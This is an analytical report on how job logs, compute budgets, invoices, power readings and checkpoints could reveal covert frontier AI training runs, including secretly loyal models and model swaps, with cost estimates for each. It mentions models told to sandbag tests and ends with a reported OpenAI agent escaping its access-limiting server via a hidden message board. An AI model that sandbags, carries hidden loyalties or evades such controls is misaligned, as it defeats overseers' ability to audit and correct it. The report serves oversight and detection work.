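# Organizational traces of secret frontier AI training runs

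## What a secret training project would have to hide, and from whom

A frontier training run is the large computation that produces an artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the best existing level of ability. Only a few companies carry out such runs, and each run uses thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The work leaves records throughout the company. Scheduling software logs which job ran on which chips, electricity use rises, suppliers send invoices, and managers move engineers between projects. Most of these records exist for routine purposes such as billing and maintenance. They could also reveal a run that the company's own leaders wanted to hide from their board, accountants or staff, although it is much less clear whether they would do so reliably.

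An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. Training sets those numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts pieces of text or other data from a huge collection, and software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. In post-training, engineers then train the model further, on chosen examples or by reinforcement learning, which *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 2026) describes as trial and error with rewards for passing tests. Post-training has usually needed less computation than pretraining, but an international group of scientists thinks efforts to improve AI are increasingly concentrated there, according to *AI Safety Report 2026* (heise online). A hidden project might therefore skip pretraining and start from a model the company already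 owns.

Inference means running a trained model to produce output, for customers or for the company's own staff, without changing the model's weights. The same chips can often do both training and inference, so a company that serves millions of users has a great deal of legitimate computation going on around any training run.

### Ordinary secrecy and covert runs

AI companies routinely train models that the public never sees. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed an internal system called Model 2 that it had no plans to release. The system appeared to be stronger than the company's best released model, and staff already used it heavily for coding and generating data. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company said that, as a standard part of research, it trains many exploratory versions it does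 not intend to release. By November, Mills had reported, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that both Anthropic and OpenAI held unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models in-house altogether.

Developers have legitimate reasons for secrecy. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) argues for more openness but grants that details about computing resources could alert competitors to a new pretraining run well before release, and that a description of safeguards could help an adversary evade them. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that governments and the public receive information about internal use only when companies choose to disclose it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues,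 2025) predicted that companies would use a growing number of advanced systems only in-house, possibly for their entire working life.

Secrecy between colleagues can also be ordinary. Anthropic's published August report also described a Model 1, though the company did not expect to deploy it widely even among its own employees, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* expects that, by default, only a few walled-off teams, the leadership and the security staff will know about the latest systems. It guesses that three to nine months typically pass between when a frontier capability first appears and when it is announced.

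Unannounced models and closed project teams are not evidence of anything improper. In the rest of this report, a covert run is a training run whose existence, size or purpose a company's leaders hide from people inside the company who are entitled to know. People are entitled to know because of their duties. Directors oversee the management, finance staff account for what the company spends, internal auditors check its controls, and safety staff assess its models. An engineer on an unrelated product is not entitled to know. A run can be very secret without being covert, for example when only thirty people know about it but they include the board, which has a full and true account. A run that three hundred people work on is still covert if the board believes they are building something else.

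### Why anyone worries about this

The fullest statement of the concern is *AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 report by Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. It examines how one person or a small group might use AI that surpasses top human experts to take over a state. One risk is that AI systems that openly obey a single leader replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a usurper has always needed. The other two risks have more to do with hidden training.

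Exclusive access means that a few people have far stronger AI capabilities than anyone around them. Forethought expects senior figures in AI companies to have a large say in how computing power is allocated, which would let them direct more of it to their own projects. They might also conceal how good the resulting models are, and in the worst case could instruct a model to do badly on tests.

A secret loyalty is a disposition in the model itself. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a particular actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users, and lists company executives among the possible beneficiaries. Forethought fears that a compromised model would pass its loyalty on to the successor it helps build, and that some later generation would end up inside a government or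 an army. In 2025 Forethought thought it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty unnoticed, because doing so took so much technical work. That judgment is somewhat out of date now, since the later paper reports that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into openly available models in a form that survives black-box auditing, meaning tests that examine only a model's inputs and outputs.

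This is an argument about what leaders could do, and it includes no documented case of an executive trying. A power-hungry executive would not strictly need a covert run either, since Forethought itself imagines chief executives demanding unrestricted access on grounds of productivity. Anthropic publicly gave selected defenders of critical systems early use of its Claude Mythos model. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* identifies an element of exclusive access in this arrangement, because it left a few private actors to decide who could have a strategically important technology. But people can criticize an open arrangement, and a board or a government can try to stop it, whereas those who might object to a covert run do not know about it.

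Secrecy could also have milder motives than a coup, and these seem likelier. AI Futures Project mentions fear of a public backlash, of spurring on competitors, and of opponents getting the project slowed or shut down. These are mostly reasons to hide a project from outsiders, but they also apply to a director who might vote against it or an employee who might talk about it.

Forethought recommends that AI companies share who is using their AI systems, for what, and with how much computing power, so that more actors can "notice risks, learn more about them, and intervene." In high-stakes cases, companies would give the details to trusted outsiders and a redacted version to the public. Independent auditors would need enough access to check that the shared information is accurate. Forethought adds in an appendix that projects using a lot of computing power could require sign-off from more people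 and a deeper review.

A year later, Charnock and colleagues turned the general idea into a list of questions for developers. These include what share of internal inference goes to internally deployed models, measured for example in chip-hours (one AI chip in use for one hour), and how many employees have access to those models and how senior they are. The answers would be useful, but they would cover only models the company has acknowledged, and the question about computing power covers inference but not training. Leaders hiding a training run would leave it out. Laws that rely on self-reporting have a similar weakness. California's SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but a summary can omit anything its writers don't know about or choose to leave out. Checking whether a developer's disclosures are complete requires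 records that somebody keeps for another reason.

### Existence, size and purpose

How much those records can reveal depends on what the leaders are hiding.

Hiding a run's existence is the hardest task, because every sign of the run has to be removed or disguised. A single authentic log entry for a job that supposedly never took place is enough to raise the question of whether there was a secret run.

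Leaders may instead admit to a run and lie about its size. They might tell the board that an experiment uses a few hundred chips when it uses tens of thousands. The project's name, staff and budget line may all be genuine, so someone who checks only that the project exists will be wrongly reassured. The lie can be detected by checking the chip-hours, the electricity use and the length of the job.

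The purpose of a training run is harder to check. Suppose a company trains its next commercial model on schedule, with the board's approval, and two people add material to the post-training data that makes the model favor the chief executive. The chip-hours and invoices would match the plan, so an accountant would find no errors. The evidence would be in the data, the code and the finished model, which few people are able to examine. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a study of tampering with AI systems, note that most post-training data comes from private sources, so an attacker generally needs inside access to corrupt it. They think companies probably vet this data less rigorously than the public data used in pretraining. Small training jobs are also common. Forethought observes that technical staff frequently adjust models in their research, and that any such adjustment could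 in principle produce a model that breaks the company's rules.

Leaders can combine these deceptions. Banerjee and Aarne describe a "model swap," in which someone trains a corrupted version of a model separately and then substitutes it for the legitimate one. The swap hides the existence of the separate training run and presents the resulting model openly under the approved model's name. As a defense, they propose recording each model's origin at every stage and using a checksum, a short code computed from the weights that changes if the weights change.

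### From a record to a response

A trace is any record or physical effect of a run that someone could notice, such as a log entry, an invoice or a rise in power use. An observer is a person or body that could notice it. Directors, accountants, auditors and engineers are observers, and so are suppliers, although they stand outside the company. For a trace to expose a covert run, four things have to be true:

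1. The trace exists, and still exists when someone looks.
2. An observer has access to it.
3. The observer sees that it is abnormal.
4. The observer is able and willing to act.

In a hypothetical case, a company owns 200,000 chips, and its chief executive and a few trusted engineers use 10,000 of them for six weeks to train a model the board doesn't know about. The training takes about ten million chip-hours.

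The company might delete its detailed job logs after thirty days. Because it owns the chips and would have paid for them anyway, the run would produce no new chip invoice, and a director who became curious later would find little evidence. Or the logs might survive, but only a team that reports to one of the trusted engineers could open them, and the finance department would receive a single total for the whole company. Even if a finance analyst got the breakdown, ten million chip-hours under "testing" might not seem unusual to her if the figure was eight million last quarter and fourteen million the quarter before.

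A colleague of hers happens to know that testing never occupies 10,000 chips in one unbroken block for six weeks, so he has found the run. He asks his manager, who tells him that the project is restricted for security reasons. The manager would say the same about a legitimate restricted project. If he drops the matter there, or takes it to a committee that asks the chief executive and accepts the same answer, the run stays hidden even though every record of it was accurate and had reached the right people.

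Senior leaders have unusual power over this sequence. Banerjee and Aarne observe that executives can often override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence internal reviews. Executives can use an override to keep observers out of the records, a business reason to make an odd figure look normal, and a friendly review to stop a complaint from going further. An engineer acting alone would have trouble doing all three.

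Leaders have to hide many traces from many observers, but the chance of exposure depends on how independent those traces and observers are, as well as on how many there are. Suppose, for illustration, that a trace survives with probability 0.9, and that an observer then has access to it with probability 0.5, recognizes it as abnormal with probability 0.3 and acts effectively with probability 0.5. The chance that this pairing exposes the run is the product, 0.0675, or about one in fifteen. Twenty such pairings, if independent, would expose the run about three times in four, since 1 − (1 − 0.0675)²⁰ is roughly 0.75. In a real company they would not be independent, because a single decision to restrict access to the project can cut off a dozen observers at once, and one believable explanation can satisfy most of the others. If all twenty pairings always succeeded or failed together, the chance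 would drop back to one in fifteen.

A second record therefore adds most when whoever controls the first has no control over it. A supplier's own count of the chips in use is more useful than another internal report that draws on the same logs. But even an outside count helps only if the person reading it notices something wrong, which depends on the size of the run relative to the company's computing capacity. Ten million chip-hours would stand out at a company that normally uses 20 million in a quarter, but much less at the company in the example, which has more than 400 million available.

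## How large a training run is beside everything else a company computes

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. Four quantities determine the total for a run:

total FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilization × seconds

Peak FLOP per second is the chip's top speed on paper. Utilization is the fraction of that speed that goes into useful training work, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Companies allocate and bill computing capacity in chip-hours, so someone checking their records would usually turn the formula around:

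chip-hours = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600)

### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, at 40% utilization. Each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the run takes 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds, or about 347 million chip-hours. To finish in 100 days, the company needs about 145,000 chips running continuously. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the chips and equipment draw about 200 megawatts. At $2 a chip-hour, the computing costs about $700 million.

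The chip speed is realistic because it almost exactly matches that of Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as the industry yardstick. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for the H800, a related chip with the same peak speed. For training in a less precise number format, they use 1.513 × 10¹⁵, which would cut the chip-hours by about a third at the same utilization.

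The 40% utilization is somewhat high. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% for pretraining, although they chose a low range partly because the H800 has slower memory and slower connections between chips than the H100. At 25%, the example would take 556 million chip-hours and cost $1.1 billion.

OpenAI's own totals allow a rough check on the price of a chip-hour. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. That is roughly triple its 2025 budget, which would therefore have been about $17 billion. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew during 2025 from the equivalent of 386,000 H100s to 1.74 million. Dividing the 2025 spending by the available chip-hours gives between $1.80 and $2.10 an hour, depending on how early in the year the new chips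 arrived.

The power figure looks slightly high for late 2025. OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts at the end of that year, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, down from about 1.6 a year earlier. Newer chips do more computation per watt. At 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the example would draw about 160 megawatts.

The example run is toward the high end of the estimated size of a real one, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the model, released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Multiplying the low ends and then the high ends gives 86 million to 396 million chip-hours, or about $170 million to $790 million at $2 per chip-hour.

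Flagship runs have not grown steadily since then. GPT-5's final training run used less computation than GPT-4.5's, according to an Epoch AI analysis that also predicted a return to larger runs with GPT-6. A frontier run in late 2026 could therefore be several times larger than the example. Under the formula, a run with ten times as much FLOP takes ten times as many chip-hours, unless its chips are faster or better used.

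### The same run in a growing company

At the end of 2023, OpenAI could not have completed the example run in 100 days even if it had stopped all its other computing. It had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s, and the run needs 145,000. The run would have taken 37% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2024 and about 8% at the end of 2025.

For the other leading developers at that date, Epoch AI's central estimates imply shares of about 9% at Google DeepMind, 12% at Anthropic, 15% at Meta's superintelligence lab and 24% at SpaceXAI. These estimates are uncertain, especially for Google and Meta, because both companies own far more chips than their frontier AI labs use and Epoch AI does not know exactly how they divide those chips.

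A company could not lose track of a quarter of its chips for three months. Eight percent is also a lot, but if the company's capacity had just quadrupled in a year, a team could receive that much without taking chips from any existing project.

A large training run can also be a small share of a company's spending. Zitron reports in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 show $19.18 billion of research and development expenses within total costs of $34 billion. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development, which Zitron believes is most likely the cost of training models. That is probably right only if "training" includes experiments and other research computing. A $700 million run would equal 6.6% of the payment to Microsoft, 3.7% of research and development expenses and 2% of total costs.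 Whether an auditor would care about a misdescribed item of that size depends on materiality, meaning whether the error would matter to a reasonable reader of the accounts.

Anthropic published its figures in October 2026, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, but press reports of the filing disagree about how much it spent on research computing. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts computing and infrastructure for research and development at $9.7 billion in the first half of the year, on top of $2.4 billion for serving customers. But *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the total compute and infrastructure expense for those six months at only $8.945 billion. Research computing cannot cost more than all computing, so the label on the $9.7 billion is almost certainly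 wrong. That figure may be Anthropic's entire research and development expense, including salaries.

The smaller total also agrees with the $8.9 billion computing bill reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Most of that bill goes to research and less than a third to serving customers. If the $2.4 billion cost of serving customers is mainly computing, about $6.5 billion remains for research and other internal uses. The example run would be about 11% of that.

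The example run would be a smaller part of what Anthropic spends on computing now. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports a computing bill of $5.6 billion for the second quarter, and *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports $9.9 billion for the third. The increase in that single quarter was six times the cost of the example run. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's computing spending for all of 2023 at $433 million, less than the cost of the run.

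An analyst who compares one quarter's total with the previous quarter's would therefore have little chance of spotting $700 million of hidden work. The run might not even add to the total, since companies pay for committed capacity whether or not they use it. To find the run, the analyst would need to know what the chips were used for.

### Final runs and experiments

Most research computing goes to work other than the final training runs that produce released models. Researchers try out ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data, test whether a method still works on a larger model, and train models that the company never releases. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, about a tenth of it on the final training runs of released models.

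Denain and Wu checked whether OpenAI was unusual by looking at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, that had disclosed their research computing costs when they went public. They estimated the FLOP behind each company's published models and converted it to dollars with the same formula as above. To allow for uncertain prices and utilization, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of research computing spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

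These percentages are rough. MiniMax's depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, whose training might have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. OpenAI's figure relies on investor documents from September 2024, which included projections for the last months of the year. All three percentages are shares of spending, and final runs would account for a larger share of the actual FLOP because experiments leave chips idle more often.

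A covert run would fall into the remaining 80 to 90%, along with every legitimate experiment and unreleased model. Outside analysts calculate this remainder by subtracting what they can match to a published model from the total. At OpenAI in 2024 it was about $4.5 billion, more than six times the cost of the example run.

Insiders can measure how a company uses its computing power instead of estimating it by subtraction. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report this allocation, and the company published a snapshot of its own. In the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's AI research computing and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

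Spread over 100 days, the example run costs about $49 million a week. If around 70% of Anthropic's third-quarter bill went to research, the run would take about 9% of research computing while it lasted, a larger share than safety work took in July. An honest breakdown of computing by purpose would have to assign that 9% to some category. But the breakdown depends on jobs being labeled accurately, and the people running a covert project may choose the labels.

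The split between experiments and final runs also affects what a covert project would cost. A newcomer would have to pay for the years of experiments that precede a frontier model. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works from the leading companies could reproduce their results for a fraction of the original cost, though the three companies they studied provide only weak evidence that this happens. A team inside a leading company is much better placed than any competitor, because it can read the experimental results and copy the code, so it might have to pay for little more than the final run.

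The same percentages give a rough idea of what final runs cost in 2026. Anthropic's computing bill in the third quarter was close to $40 billion at an annual rate. If 70% of that goes to research, and a tenth of the research share goes to final runs, Anthropic spends about $2.8 billion a year on final runs for several models. This is only an extrapolation from other companies and earlier years, but it suggests that a flagship run could now cost more than $1 billion.

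### Three sizes of covert project

So far we have assumed that the hidden project is a complete frontier training run, but leaders could often get what they want from a secret project with much less compute.

They could start from a model the company already has and give it further post-training, perhaps to make it much better at hacking or AI research. Epoch AI assumes that post-training for OpenAI's o-series, an early family of reasoning models, took between 1 and 30% of the FLOP used to train the underlying model. For a model of the size in the example, that would be 5 × 10²⁴ to 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

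The chip-hours fall by less than the FLOP because reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently. The model has to generate many attempts at a problem before the software can adjust its weights, and chip utilization is lower while it generates them than during training. At 10% utilization, a covert post-training project in this range could take as few as 14 million chip-hours or as many as 417 million, which is more than the whole example run. The range is based on models from 2024, and developers have since put more effort into post-training.

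The six-week project in the previous section, at about ten million chip-hours, is close to the bottom of this range. Using the same chip-hours to pretrain a new model at 40% utilization would provide about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is within Epoch AI's range for the training compute of GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024 that is now far behind the frontier. Leaders who want the most capable system possible would do better to build on the company's best existing model.

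A small fine-tune that changes a model's loyalties takes far less compute. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per token (a word or piece of a word) for each weight the model uses. Training a model that uses a trillion weights per token on 100 million tokens of examples that favor the chief executive would therefore take 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At 10% utilization, that is about 1,700 chip-hours, which 256 chips could finish in under seven hours for around $3,300.

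The first attempt would probably not produce a loyalty that both works reliably and survives testing. A hundred attempts would bring the total to about 170,000 chip-hours and $330,000. The numbers of examples and attempts are guesses, but even if both were ten times larger, the project would cost only about $33 million.

The last column of the table compares each project with the roughly 15 billion chip-hours that OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would supply in a year.

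| Project | Total FLOP | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Share of a year's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full frontier run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 347 million | $700 million | 2.3% |
| Post-training, high estimate | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 417 million | $830 million | 2.7% |
| Post-training, low estimate | 5 × 10²⁴ | 14 million | $28 million | 0.09% |
| Loyalty fine-tune, 100 attempts | 6 × 10²² | 170,000 | $330,000 | 0.001% |
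| Loyalty fine-tune, one attempt | 6 × 10²⁰ | 1,700 | $3,300 | 0.00001% |

A full frontier run uses about 200,000 times as many chip-hours as a single attempt at a loyalty fine-tune, and about 2,000 times as many as a hundred attempts. Someone who slipped the loyalty examples into a scheduled post-training run would need almost no additional computing.

The exclusive access that Forethought worries about requires a more capable model, so leaders who wanted it in secret would need a new frontier run or a lot of post-training. A secret loyalty only requires changing a model the company is already building openly, so it is much harder to find by counting chips.

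If a company with OpenAI's late-2025 capacity could match 99% of its yearly chip-hours to projects its board knows about, that would be impressive for a research organization, but the unexplained 1% would still be about 150 million chip-hours. That is too little for a full frontier run, but enough for the low-end post-training project about eleven times over, or the hundred-attempt loyalty project about 900 times.

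## Compute allocation, job logs and data-center operations

In the hypothetical company described earlier, the chief executive's team used 10,000 of 200,000 chips for six weeks. That five percent is easy to miss in a quarterly total, but a job of that size also creates work for people such as the engineers who run the scheduling software, the technicians who replace broken parts and the staff who manage storage and power.

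### Getting the chips

AI companies don't have enough chips for everyone who wants them, so a large job starts with a request. At OpenAI, leaders reassessed each team's computing budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between reviews, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). By early 2026, OpenAI researchers had to apply to top executives for computing "credits," according to The American Bazaar's summary of a Financial Times investigation.

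Compute allocation produces a list of how many chips each team may use and who approved each allocation. Each team knows its own share, while senior leaders and their planning staff can see everyone's. The absence of a covert run from the list is weak evidence that none exists, because the people who could order one also decide what goes on the list.

An administrator then enters the approved amount as a quota in the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips. The quota caps the number of chips a team can use at once. A scheduler typically logs the account that submitted each job, the project it counts against, the number of chips, and the start and end times. The engineers who maintain the system can usually read these entries for every team, but there are far too many to go through one by one. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports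 that ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, had 778,135 training jobs in three months, or more than 8,000 a day.

Sorting the log by number of chips takes seconds and would put a 10,000-chip job near the top, but it would not help find a loyalty fine-tune on 256 chips. Unusual small and medium jobs are also common in research. Meta found in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) that the jobs in its research clusters were more varied than work on language models would suggest.

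Once the job has its chips, it reads training data from storage. The datasets and models often exceed hundreds of gigabytes, according to *L4* (2025), an analysis of 428 failed training jobs. Storage systems can log which account opened which files, though the storage team may look at those logs only when something breaks. Full disks and file-system faults caused about 5,000 incidents in the three months of ByteDance data. The file log is more useful than the scheduler entry for working out what a run was for, because it identifies the data that went into the model, but someone would still have to open the files and understand them.

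### Breakdowns and restarts

In a standard training run, all the chips work in step, so one faulty chip can stop the rest. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a later Meta job on about 32,000 chips. It gives a rate of one failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 chips.

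If each server has eight chips, Meta's figures from the two smaller jobs imply 120 to 200 unexpected interruptions for the six-week covert project. The full frontier run in the previous section, on 145,000 chips for 100 days, would probably have more than 8,000.

Each interruption could lead someone to ask what the job is, but software handles most of them by removing the faulty machine and restarting the job. Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times during 54 days of Llama 3 training. ByteDance's recovery system kept a three-month job productive for up to 97% of the time. That job ran on 9,600 chips, almost exactly the size of the covert project.

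A technician repairing a server sees a fault, such as bad memory, that could also have occurred during approved work. The repair ticket is therefore little evidence of a secret run unless someone matches it with the scheduler log. Outside repairers face the same limit, although they may visit often. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM as reporting hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month, with many cases requiring the vendor.

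When software can't diagnose a fault, engineers have to work much more closely with the model. In the 32,000-chip job, numerical errors caused 37 interruptions. Meta's engineers traced them to seven servers, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case they found 32 corrupted values among the model's two trillion weights and traced them to the server responsible. An engineer who did this for a covert run would learn how large the model was.

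The project's leaders could keep other engineers away and have their own team do the troubleshooting. But slow repairs waste a lot of computing time in a big run. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that if a 100,000-chip job needs ten minutes to recover from each failure, it does useful work only 44% of the time.

Restarts also split a long training job into many shorter runs in the logs. One ByteDance job on 1,000 chips went through 28 separate runs in ten days, partly because of faults and partly because engineers kept changing the code. At that rate, a six-week job would consist of nearly 120 runs, and someone searching the log for one unbroken six-week block might find nothing.

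Whether a restarted job appears as a new log entry would depend on the recovery method. In Meta's simplest procedure, a failed job releases all its chips and requests them again, which would normally create a new entry. A job with spare machines may not have to do this. Adding up chip-hours by account, or linking jobs through the saved model each one loads when it starts, would be safer than relying on individual entries.

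The most detailed records may disappear before anyone can examine them. Meta's fault-finding tool collects data from every chip every 5 to 20 seconds but stores it only temporarily in the servers' memory. An investigator a month later would probably have to rely on the scheduler log and the files the team had saved.

### Saved models

Those files include checkpoints, copies of the model that the job saves during training so that it can resume after a failure. Checkpoints often take up terabytes, and Wan and colleagues cite 30 minutes as a common interval between saves. At that rate, a six-week job would save about 2,000 of them. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, keeping them all would take about four petabytes, so the team would presumably delete most of them. Storage administrators can see how much space each account uses, and they would notice a sudden increase of a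 few petabytes because they have to find room for it.

Leaders can order the deletion of logs, but they have to keep at least one checkpoint, the finished model, for the project to have been worthwhile. If a series of checkpoints survives, it would also supply the record of a model's origin that Banerjee and Aarne recommend.

Checkpoints are one of the few traces that don't shrink when a training run uses less compute. A full copy of a trillion-weight model takes up two terabytes whether the team trained it for six weeks or seven hours. Checkpoints have limited value to investigators, though, because researchers routinely copy and adjust large models, and engineers can save only the changes to a model, which take much less space.

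### Electricity

At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, the covert project would draw about 14 of the company's 280 megawatts. Data-center operators might see the increase if the chips had been idle before, but total consumption would hardly change if the chips had been busy with other work.

Training has a distinctive effect on power use from second to second. The chips calculate at nearly full power, then pause together to exchange results. An H100's power draw falls by about 80% within milliseconds during such a pause, according to *EasyRider* (2026). *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports that the swings in the largest jobs can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts. For 10,000 H100s at about 700 watts each, an 80% drop would be 5.6 megawatts.

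The electric utility is unlikely to notice a covert run this way. Utilities compare planned with actual power use every 5 to 15 minutes, according to Choukse and colleagues. Swings that last a few seconds average out over that time, and the utility has no list of jobs to compare them with. It might notice swings large enough to disturb the grid, but these can have other causes. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) lists oscillations of 14.7 cycles per second at a Dominion data center and about 11 at a Meta data center, and notes that instability can begin in a data center's own power equipment. Most swings in the training job that Choukse and colleagues measured were slower, at 0.2 to 3 cycles per second.

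Companies also have good reasons to smooth out these power swings. One method in the Microsoft paper has the chips do meaningless calculations during the pauses. *EasyRider* proposes batteries and filters in each server rack to spread an abrupt drop in power over 30 seconds or more before it reaches the grid. Only people with access to chip or rack readings could then see the swings and perhaps work out what kind of job was running.

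### Who misses the chips

Unlike most of the observers discussed so far, researchers waiting for chips have a personal stake in how the company uses them. Goldman (2026), in *Even Nvidia’s own research teams can’t get enough GPUs*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has described allocating chips as "pain and suffering." Even at Nvidia, which designs the chips, the head of applied deep learning research told Goldman that one of his main jobs was getting more of them for his teams. Nvidia's chief executive usually answers that they have already been sold. Brockman said at a conference covered in Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win* that there won't be enough computing power in the world to meet demand.

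When chips are scarce, any team could in principle help detect a secret training run, because a team that loses 1,000 chips sees its experiments slow down and has a strong motive to find out who took them. The best-documented dispute over lost chips suggests that teams do notice the loss but have trouble learning more.

In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised a new team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team was to work on controlling future AI systems smarter than people. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never got close to that share. Leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for flex capacity. The vice president of research conveyed these refusals, and the chief technology officer helped make them. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety*, a summary of a later New Yorker investigation,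 puts the team's share at 1 to 2%.

This team was in an unusually good position to complain, because the promise was public and one of the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever, sat on OpenAI's board for the first few months. Even so, the shortfall became public only in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned and the company had disbanded the team. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had ever defined how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year, or very little for three years and the rest in the fourth. Without an agreed figure, the team could not easily prove in any one quarter that the company had broken its promise.

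The complaints continued under the later credit system. Ten current and former employees told the Financial Times that researchers working on anything other than large language models increasingly had their requests for credits denied or received too few to test their ideas.

None of these accounts suggests that the chips went to a secret project. The usual complaint is that OpenAI put its main products first. But scarcity is hard to use as a sign of a covert run, because a team would get the same refusal whether its chips went to a covert run or to ChatGPT. The team knows how many chips it didn't get, but has to rely on others to learn where they went.

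How easily a chip shortage exposes a secret run also depends on where the run's chips come from. If the hypothetical company divides its 200,000 chips equally among 40 teams, each has 5,000. Taking all 10,000 from two teams would shut them down, and they would demand an explanation. Taking 250 from each team would slow everyone by 5%, which is hard to distinguish from the effect of a bad week of hardware faults. The most likely source at a fast-growing company is probably a new delivery, in which case no team loses any chips.

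Customers are the exception because they notice missing capacity almost immediately. In June 2025, a routine software update disconnected many of OpenAI's servers from the network. About 35% of ChatGPT requests failed at the peak, and OpenAI says its engineers received alerts as soon as the incident began.

### Heavy use that went unnoticed or unstopped

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March. Over three weeks, the attackers used about $600,000 in credits on publicly available models. That is nearly twice the estimated cost of a hundred attempts at a loyalty fine-tune, and METR is far smaller than a frontier AI company.

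METR gives three reasons for missing the theft. Its staff often run very large evaluations, and were so used to strange error messages about usage limits that they didn't take them as a sign of heavy use. Its internal dashboard did not show all users the requests that had hit those limits. And the model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so no bill limited use, and METR could not at the time set a spending limit on that kind of key. Staff discovered the theft when they realized that the increase in use did not belong to any evaluation. METR has since added spending alerts where it can.

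A frontier company's committed capacity has much the same effect as METR's free credits, since extra use adds nothing to the bill.

A small software company in Mexico typically spent $180 a month on AI before thieves used a stolen key to run up about $82,000 in charges in roughly two days, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026). They took far less than those who stole from METR, but the bill was more than 450 times the usual amount, too large to mistake for normal business.

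On June 26, 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) took control of an internal server that was supposed to limit what agents could reach. According to Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, a security tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Another internal team had seen an agent use the message board a month earlier. Other agents used the server so heavily that it crashed about a week after the takeover. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*, based on a talk by OpenAI researchers, describes the crash as the event that finally got the staff's attention, but OpenAI's technical report, published later in August, corrects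 that account.

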